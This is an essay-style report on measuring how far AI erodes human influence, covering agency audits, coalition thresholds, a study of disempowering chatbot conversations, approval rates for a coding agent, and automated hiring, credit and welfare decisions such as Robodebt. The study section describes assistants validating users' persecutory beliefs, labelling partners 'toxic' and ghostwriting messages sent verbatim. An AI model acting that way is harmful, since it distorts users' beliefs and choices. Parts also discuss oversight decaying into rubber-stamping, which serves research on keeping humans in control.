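Gafni (2025) studied groups that can vote to replace their own voting rule, and proved that, under certain assumptions about members' beliefs and about ties, dictatorship is the only rule that can never be voted out. The theorem is not about AI, and real constitutions last for other reasons too, but it shows that shared power may be less stable than concentrated power even if no one seizes control.

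Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, modelled the loss of skills. They assume that a good decision combines general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of the particular case. People add to the shared knowledge as they learn for themselves, and AI that acts for them gives them less reason to learn. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the harm to shared knowledge outweighs the benefits, and there can be a tipping point. The tipping point is a mathematical result that has not been measured, so nobody can yet say how close any profession is to it.

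### What RAND recommends

Existing evaluations test what a model can do and whether it is safe. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers also build agency evaluations, which test whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or filters the options. For this purpose, RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could run when a new model comes out.

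Policymakers should also consider human participation thresholds, which set a minimum number of people in the decisive coalitions for matters such as democratic government, military force and critical infrastructure. In the committee of five, reserving at least three seats for humans would let people decide without AI and prevent AI from deciding without people. The right number depends on the voting rule. If the committee needed four votes to act, two AI members could block any proposal that the three people supported.

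Organisations should monitor the composition of coalitions over time, because each change may not look alarming on its own. They should also check whether they could put people back in charge. To do that, a welfare office that has automated its decisions would have to keep staff who know the rules and have recent practice applying them.

Thresholds are probably the easiest of these to turn into law and the easiest to satisfy on paper, since an office could meet any minimum by paying people to click "approve". Reversibility is harder to fake because an office can test it by switching the software off for a week, although the test costs money and would make some applicants wait longer.

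### Indicators for a whole society

RAND's metrics need an identifiable group and a rule for how it decides. Much of people's influence over markets and culture involves neither. Kulveit and colleagues proposed broader indicators for these areas in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

For the economy, they suggested tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, the fraction of companies that AI mainly controls, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggested tracking the proportion of widely consumed content that AI makes, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI are. For politics, they suggested tracking AI's role in legal proceedings, policymaking and propaganda, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it.

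These indicators vary in quality. Unsupervised spending is close to what the thesis is about, and a company's accounts could in principle show it. The complexity of legislation is much weaker evidence, since tax codes were already complex before AI, and AI might help lawyers understand laws they cannot follow today.

In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, who wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with Kulveit and colleagues, listed open problems in measuring human influence. Researchers still had to work out how to combine indicators into a representative set, allow for important things that nobody can measure, and present the results to governments, which may have their own reasons to reduce people's influence. They also had to avoid Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. Douglas expected "red tape" against gradual disempowerment to fail in the long term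 but thought it crucial in the short term, which makes the choice of measure urgent.

A few people have since built trackers. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators and news specifically about gradual disempowerment. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a combined measure of how power shifts among the groups involved in AI. It could show a few companies gaining power over everyone else, but it does not measure people's influence against that of machines.

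ThinkWright's *AI Delegation Curve* (2026) is an ambitious attempt that combines surveys, company reports and public datasets into one score from 0 to 100. The score was 45.8 in the second quarter of 2026, up 8.1 points since 2025. An older description on the software directory Svelte Themes presented it as the percentage of consequential decisions that AI makes. ThinkWright now says it is not a literal share of decisions, which is more honest but leaves the score without a unit.

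The older description compares the Delegation Curve to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that began in the 1950s. The Keeling Curve measures one substance, and two laboratories can check each other's readings. The Delegation Curve averages across nine areas as different as stock trading, customer support and medical diagnosis, so its level depends on how its makers weight them. Whether it rises or falls might still be informative if they kept the method fixed.

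### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud studied individuals in conversation with AI. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and Douglas and Duvenaud had also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions do not match those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince them that the forest is degraded scrub, press them to put economic needs above nature when they do not think so, or draft a public comment for them that fails to express their view.

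The researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for these distortions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment options and much of what the patient understands about their own health. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses it.

Their sample was about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each type of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped and summarised the patterns, so no researcher had to read individual users' conversations.

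Anthropic estimated that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to severely distort value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to severely distort actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with the potential to severely distort beliefs.

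The rates varied greatly by subject. These are approximate figures from a chart that Anthropic published with the study, for conversations with moderate or severe potential of any type:

| Subject | Share with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% |
| Legal and government | 3% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% |
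| Software development | near 0% |

The paper gives slightly lower figures for the top three subjects, about 8%, 5% and 5%. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall average doesn't show what happens when people ask about their personal lives.

In the worst cases, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that conspirators were following them, declared their partners "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users generally asked for this, typically with questions like "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and few pushed back on the answers.

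The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of harm related to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

### Approval and change over time

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, the ones that worried the researchers, those with moderate or severe potential, got a higher share of thumbs up than average. That share was below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

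This matters because AI companies use people's ratings to train models. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a program trained to score answers as people would, on up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much, although the raw ratings had suggested that the share might rise more.

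In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise appeared even within high-risk subjects, so a change in topics cannot fully explain it. But people who click a rating button are not typical users. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may have made up a smaller share of the ratings. The study cannot separate these causes.

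### How far the study can be trusted

Anthropic studied its own product and used its own model as the judge. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean confusing moderate with severe. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise, and they published their prompts so that other companies could repeat the work. Outsiders cannot easily repeat it because the companies hold the conversations.

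The larger gap is between the individual conversations Sharma and colleagues studied and a society's institutions. They acknowledge that gradual disempowerment is more structural and permanent than anything they measured. They suggest the two are linked because people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects their members' values badly, more of the economy and culture will drift from what people want. The study does not test this.

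It does add information that a count of seats lacks, because a person who sends every message exactly as the AI wrote it keeps all their formal power and is still, in RAND's terms, a decisive coalition of one.

### Records of delegation at work

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system handles. The best available data of this sort come from programmers, whose tools record each approval. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions, including those with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

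Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, as a manager does with a trusted employee, rather than gradually giving up control. The approval rate is also ambiguous, since users could approve about 93% of requests either because the agent is right that often or because they never read them.

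Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, distinguishes automation from augmentation, in which a person learns from the AI, gets feedback or works through a task with it. PPC Land reports that augmentation accounted for 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. These figures show no sign of people withdrawing. However, Anthropic found that automated use dominated where businesses connect their own software to the model, and a count of chats would not include a welfare office's program.

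Broader surveys measure AI adoption, which doesn't show whether people or AI make the decisions. EY, a consultancy, found that 16% of people had used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the adoption of generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, at close to 53% of the population.

### Using AI without losing influence

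People who use AI for everything may be gaining power. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) argues that when AI agents carry out the work, people have more room to direct it. Microsoft sells such agents, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Boudreaux himself says he can now write apps and simulations he never expected to manage. He still works out his own ideas before asking a model because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

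*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, supports tracking the problem but also raises the objection. It argues that if everyone uses AI to write code, they are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense, and many will be glad of the help. Sharma and colleagues take a similar view of lost skills. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not less able to live by their values.

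The objection is strong against adoption rates, the share of content made with AI, and the Delegation Curve, because all three would rise whether AI was strengthening people or replacing them. It is much weaker against RAND's composition metric, which changes only when AI gets a vote or a person loses one, so it stays the same if a committee member uses AI to prepare for every meeting. The metric fails when people keep their votes but stop thinking about how to cast them.

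The post suggests ways to detect this, including sending human overseers examples they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. The results help interpret an approval rate that is otherwise ambiguous. If an overseer approves 93% of genuine requests but catches nearly all the planted errors, the approvals probably reflect good work by the AI. If the overseer approves the errors too, the review is a formality. A commenter pointed out that such tests tend to use errors that are easy to anticipate, and miss failures caused by an institution's incentives. For example, an official may spot a wrongful refusal and say nothing for fear of being held liable, or report it and wait months for anyone to act.

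Another test is whether people can predict what a system will do. The post compares an artist who realises a particular vision with somebody who prompts an AI for images and keeps the best ones. The person prompting the AI gets far more pictures but has less idea what the next one will look like. Formal measures of power that count the outcomes a person could bring about don't account for whether the person can predict those outcomes. Someone with a remote control for the whole universe would score very highly on them, even without knowing what the buttons did.

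Researchers can also ask people whether they feel in control, and Anthropic began a survey in April 2026 that asks users how AI is changing their work. Self-reports are useful because a person's sense of control is part of what the argument is about. But in Sharma and colleagues' study, users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, so self-reports may be least reliable where the distortion is worst.

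None of these tests fully addresses the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that much of people's influence comes from being needed. A programmer who directs ten AI agents may catch every planted error, predict what the agents will do and feel more capable than ever, while the employer needs a tenth as many programmers and has less reason to listen to any of them. Measuring this would require estimating how long an institution could run if its people stopped cooperating. RAND's reversibility check comes close, since an office that cannot function without its staff has also kept the people who could take over from the software. When most of Kungsbacka's social workers left, the town still needed people to decide cases, but their departure would have mattered much less if software could have decided them all.

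## Automated decisions on hiring, credit and public benefits

Employers, banks and welfare offices decide on applicants one at a time. Each decision leaves a record, so people can count the decisions, and applicants can complain about them. If people can tame any part of gradual disempowerment, it is probably the automation of these decisions, and governments have been trying for several years. They have mostly measured whether the decisions are fair or correct, and have paid less attention to whether a person still makes them.

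### Hiring in New York City

Many employers now use software to score, rank or filter job applicants before a recruiter reads their applications, so recruiters may never see the lowest-ranked applicants. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of such tools. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

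The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the formula for the impact ratio, the measure used in audits under Local Law 144. The auditor divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 60%, or 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8, which here means fewer than 48 women selected, as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

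The department's own example shows how much the results depend on the choice of groups. Among its 2,571 imaginary applicants, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial group falls below 0.84. When the auditor combines race and sex, however, Native American women have a ratio of 0.79, because the tool selected seven of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do, provided the summary gives the reason and the group's numbers. Leaving out such small groups is statistically reasonable, but here it removes the only ratio that would worry a regulator.

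Some tools score people without selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is a perfect 1.00. But the ten highest scorers could still all be men, and an employer who interviewed only those ten would interview no women.

Averaging across jobs can hide bias too. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role. For example, a tool could select 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for engineering jobs, then 40 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants for warehouse jobs. Overall, it selects 100 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio of Black to white selection rates is 1.00, but for engineering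 jobs the ratio is 0.67.

The law is narrower than it seems, and employers have considerable control over whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one of them would need an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

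*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not use automated hiring tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complying or evading the law.

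Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told the same research group that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that figure, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Those clients had a clear financial motive, since the largest fine for a single continuing violation would be $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.67 could help somebody win a discrimination case worth more. The sample came from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

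State auditors then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer.

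The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full. It refused to set up a way to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to study why so few people complained. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was losing three in four calls, so it would not have seen much. Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a department with a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. He used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities.

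Better enforcement would still not show whether the software picks people who can do the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes that civil rights law applies this test to any screening device. An impact ratio doesn't measure this, since an employer who chose people by lottery would score close to 1.00. Burrows also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory without any intent to discriminate. New York's law depends on that doctrine because it has no penalty of its own for a bad ratio. The law also doesn't measure the bias of human recruiters, so the audits can't show whether the software treats applicants better or worse than people did.

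### Credit scores in the European Union

Lenders have replaced much of a loan officer's judgment with a score. In Germany they often buy it from SCHUFA, a private company that uses the records of similar people to predict how likely a person is to repay. The EU's main rule on such decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards permits it. Even then, people must be able to get a human to intervene, present their case and contest the result.

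The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word was its weak point. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but said that the details were a trade secret and that its customers made the decisions. In 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020.

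In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the loan applicant on the main point. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The EU judges therefore held that calculating the score is a decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on the score. Otherwise, they reasoned, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had not made. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, the judges found that a program was in practice part of the decisive coalition, even though a bank employee formally made the final decision.

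According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring. In February 2025, the EU court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a cheap contract. It added that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how the program used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the secret against the person's rights.

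Article 22 contains no measure comparable to the impact ratio. Lenders have their own measure, the default rate, and German law also requires credit scores to be based on a recognised statistical method. But the default rate covers only people who got a loan. If a lender relies on a score to reject 100 people who would have repaid, its default rate doesn't change. The lender could find such mistakes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, though some of them would default.

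The right is also slow to enforce. OQ complained in October 2018 and got her ruling in December 2023. She had to find a lawyer and appeal against the regulator that was meant to protect her. The judgment will help others who know that a score was behind their refusal, but lenders can respond by giving the score slightly less weight or having an employee look at each refusal for a few seconds. A court would then have to decide whether the lender still drew "strongly" on the score.

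### Australia's Robodebt

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records show income over a longer period, usually a year. When the two differed, compliance officers used to investigate, and could ask the employer for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. From 2015 to 2019, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the welfare agency automated the comparison and required recipients to explain any difference. At its peak the system started about 20,000 cases a week. If people did not reply, or no longer had payslips from years before, the system spread their income evenly across the fortnights in the period and billed them for any apparent overpayment.

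The arithmetic fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, she earned A$500 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150, the program concludes that the agency overpaid her by A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in all. She owes nothing. (The figures are invented, and the real rules had more steps.)

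Ministers judged the scheme by how much money it would save. Several checks should have caught the error. A government lawyer advised in 2014 that averaging in this way would not be consistent with the law. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled against such debts in 2017, but the rulings were not public, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The national ombudsman looked into the scheme that year and did not challenge its legality. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled him.

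Litigation stopped the scheme. Deanna Amato sued with the help of a legal aid service after the agency seized her tax refund to pay a supposed debt. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

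Robodebt used no AI in the modern sense, only simple income averaging. It caused harm mainly because people had removed the officer who would have asked for a payslip before sending a bill.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks the claims later. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score the risk that a claim was wrong, and staff examined the highest-scoring claims by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials reviewing the flagged claims received no information about why the model had flagged them.

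The officials then made parents return the entire benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the fees. A small gap in the paperwork could mean repaying tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Under political pressure to be tough on fraud, the tax authority had a special team that was expected to bring in at least as much money as it cost.

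A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and a few journalists spent years exposing the affair. A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts had all played a part in violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000.

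Agencies should remove nationality from their models, but a model that flagged Dutch and foreign parents equally often would have spread the ruinous repayments more evenly without making them smaller. The bigger problem was the repayment rule, which people wrote, applied and upheld in court.

A narrower audit can still be useful. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined the profile that the Dutch student grants agency, DUO, used to choose which students to check for misuse. The government later set aside €61 million to compensate students after finding that the checks had indirectly discriminated against those with a migration background. The paper also lists common obstacles to auditing, including restricted access to data, disputes over who counts as a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty about which measure of fairness suits the case.

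### Two broader laws, both delayed

The EU and Colorado have each tried to cover hiring, credit and much else in one law, and neither law is yet in full effect. The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including analysing CVs and assessing loan applications. The rules for these uses were originally due to apply in August 2026 (Euronews, 2025). They cover risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight (Pinsent Masons, *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*). An amending regulation came out on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

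The rules for stand-alone systems, such as a program that ranks CVs, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to make sure companies had the technical standards first. This is reasonable, since a duty to manage risk has little effect until somebody defines how to do it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments widen the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias. This should make auditing easier.

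Colorado went further and replaced its 2024 law before it took effect. That law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. Legislators had first postponed it from February to June 2026. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

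ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Companies must still tell people about automated decisions and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists human review among the duties that remain. Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government.

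The new Colorado law is broader than New York's in one respect, because it covers software that "materially influences" a decision, while New York's covers only software that outweighs every other criterion or overrules a person. Article 22 as written covers only decisions made entirely by software, but the SCHUFA judgment extended it. Each of these thresholds gives companies a reason to involve a person, since the more that person appears to decide, the fewer duties the company has.

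### The person who reviews the decision

Human review is also the usual remedy for a bad automated decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that called for it. The research available at the time suggested that people review algorithms badly, following a program when it is wrong and overruling it when it is right. Green also argued that requiring review makes things worse, because a faulty system then looks safe and the blame shifts from the agency and its supplier to the clerk. He wanted agencies to show that an algorithm was suitable for a decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight would work, before putting both to a democratic vote or public review.

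Later experiments mostly support the first objection. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

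In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with or without help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. They knew that no real applicant would be harmed, and recruiters filling real vacancies might be more careful or more rushed.

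Defenders of human review have evidence from real offices. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's program show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it sometimes took a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the callers' accounts and access to the family's records.

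*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human, but the civil servants in the third experiment were not. Perhaps the scandal had made them careful, in which case their caution might wear off.

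Differences in what reviewers know help reconcile the studies. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information that it lacked. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's data can add little except a second opinion, which is often worse, but an applicant who appeals can supply new evidence, such as a payslip. Robodebt's victims tended to win before the tribunal for this reason. A clerk who only approved the income averages on a screen would not have helped them.

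Some defenders of human review also argue that it does more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list other purposes, such as treating people with dignity, having somebody to hold responsible and slowing a process down. They argue that lawmakers should state which purpose they intend, because it determines what training and powers a reviewer needs. For example, a reviewer who has to correct the program needs independent information and permission to disagree, while one who only has to listen needs time.

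Green's second objection holds up better than his first. An agency can truthfully report that a person reviewed every case, as the Dutch tax authority could have, without the public learning whether review changes anything. European regulators have tried to deal with this. Their guidance on Article 22 requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and the AI Act will require companies to make overseers aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Neither requires proof that overseers correct errors, which is what Green asked for.

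### The six questions

The table applies the six-question test for a manageable piece to each domain.

| | Hiring in New York | Credit in the EU | Benefits in Australia and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parties agree on the problem? | Mostly, on race and sex bias | Partly: lenders want accuracy, borrowers want reasons | On paying the right amount, yes; on how much fraud there is, no |
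| Is there a measure the measured party does not control? | No | Partly: defaults, but only among people who got loans | Yes, payslips and appeals, but the agencies looked at money recovered |
| Do effects show soon enough to correct? | Within a year, if the employer publishes | Wrongful refusals may never show | At once to the victims, after years to the public |
| Can the step be undone? | The tool, yes; the lost job, rarely | Mostly, though a missed home may be gone | Money, yes; illness, family breakdown and death, no |
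| Does some body have authority? | Over employers, yes; hardly over software vendors | Yes, regulators and courts | Yes, but the agency was also the offender |
| Is coupling to the rest weak? | No: it relies on federal discrimination law | Moderate: landlords and phone companies also use scores | No: a false debt affects rent, health and family |

Hiring looks the most tractable of the three, because legislators could change its worst answer. The city could make every large employer declare whether it uses such software, keep the audits in a public register and choose the auditors itself. Employers would object to the cost and the risk of lawsuits, and Colorado's experience suggests they might well succeed.

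In public benefits, taming a small part of the problem would work better than trying to tame all of it. "Does this debt match the person's payslips?" is close to a tame question because the parties accept the answer, the agency does not write the payslips, and an officer can check before anyone pays. "Is this person a fraud risk?" is much less tame, since the answer depends on whom the agency has chosen to investigate in the past. In both scandals, an agency treated something like the second question as though it were as settled as the first.

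Credit is an intermediate case. Regulators could require lenders to report on loans they approve at random, but the parties would still disagree about what they owe a person who is statistically a bad risk and has done nothing wrong.

### Fair decisions and human influence

If New York's employers all reached an impact ratio of 1.00, credit scores predicted defaults perfectly and no agency ever billed anyone for a debt they did not owe, many people would be better off. But these results would show almost nothing about how much influence people had kept, because a program that decides everything alone could meet all three standards, and human recruiters with full control often would not.

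Accuracy might even reduce people's influence. Outsiders use complaints, appeals and lawsuits to find out about a system and force its owners to change it. If a program is right 99 times in 100, fewer people complain, and the office has less reason to keep staff who can decide cases without it. An applicant whose case it gets wrong may then find nobody who can decide it properly. This is a guess, and a well-run office could keep an appeals team anyway, but no law discussed here requires the office to check that the team could still do the work without the program.

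The scandals also only partly support the gradual disempowerment thesis, since people were in charge throughout. Australian ministers chose income averaging and could have dropped it at any time. The software let them pursue hundreds of thousands of people without needing hundreds of officers to agree that each debt was real. Some officers did object, and their managers overrode them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state's dependence on its clerks restrains it, and Robodebt is a fair example of a government escaping that restraint with very simple software.

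Lawyers, tribunal members, journalists and members of parliament, all from outside the agencies concerned, restored restraint by ending both schemes. This took more than four years in Australia and longer in the Netherlands.

Influence can be measured better for decisions about individuals than for the economy or culture. An agency could publish how many refusals a person reconsidered using new evidence, how many of those changed, how long the reviews took, and how often repeated reversals led somebody to change the rule. The last figure is the most informative, because overturning one debt helps one person but doesn't change the program. Neither Local Law 144 nor Article 22 requires anyone to publish these figures.

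## Work, culture and state force: pieces that resist taming

An automated decision about a job, a loan or a benefit concerns one person, who can complain. Gradual disempowerment also includes changes that involve no decision about a particular person. Wages may shrink as a share of national income, teenagers may confide in AI companions instead of friends, and an army may need fewer soldiers. These larger pieces all fail the six-question test, but on different questions.

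### Work

Work has the best statistics. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and by late 2026 a quarter of them did. In computing and publishing the figure was above 60%, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Goldman Sachs report. The bank also counts the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the bank's total of 208,000 with 319,000 extra construction jobs at data centres.

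Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because the layoff count includes only cuts that companies publicly blamed on AI, and the construction jobs may disappear when the buildings are finished. The layoff count also misses vacancies that employers left unfilled.

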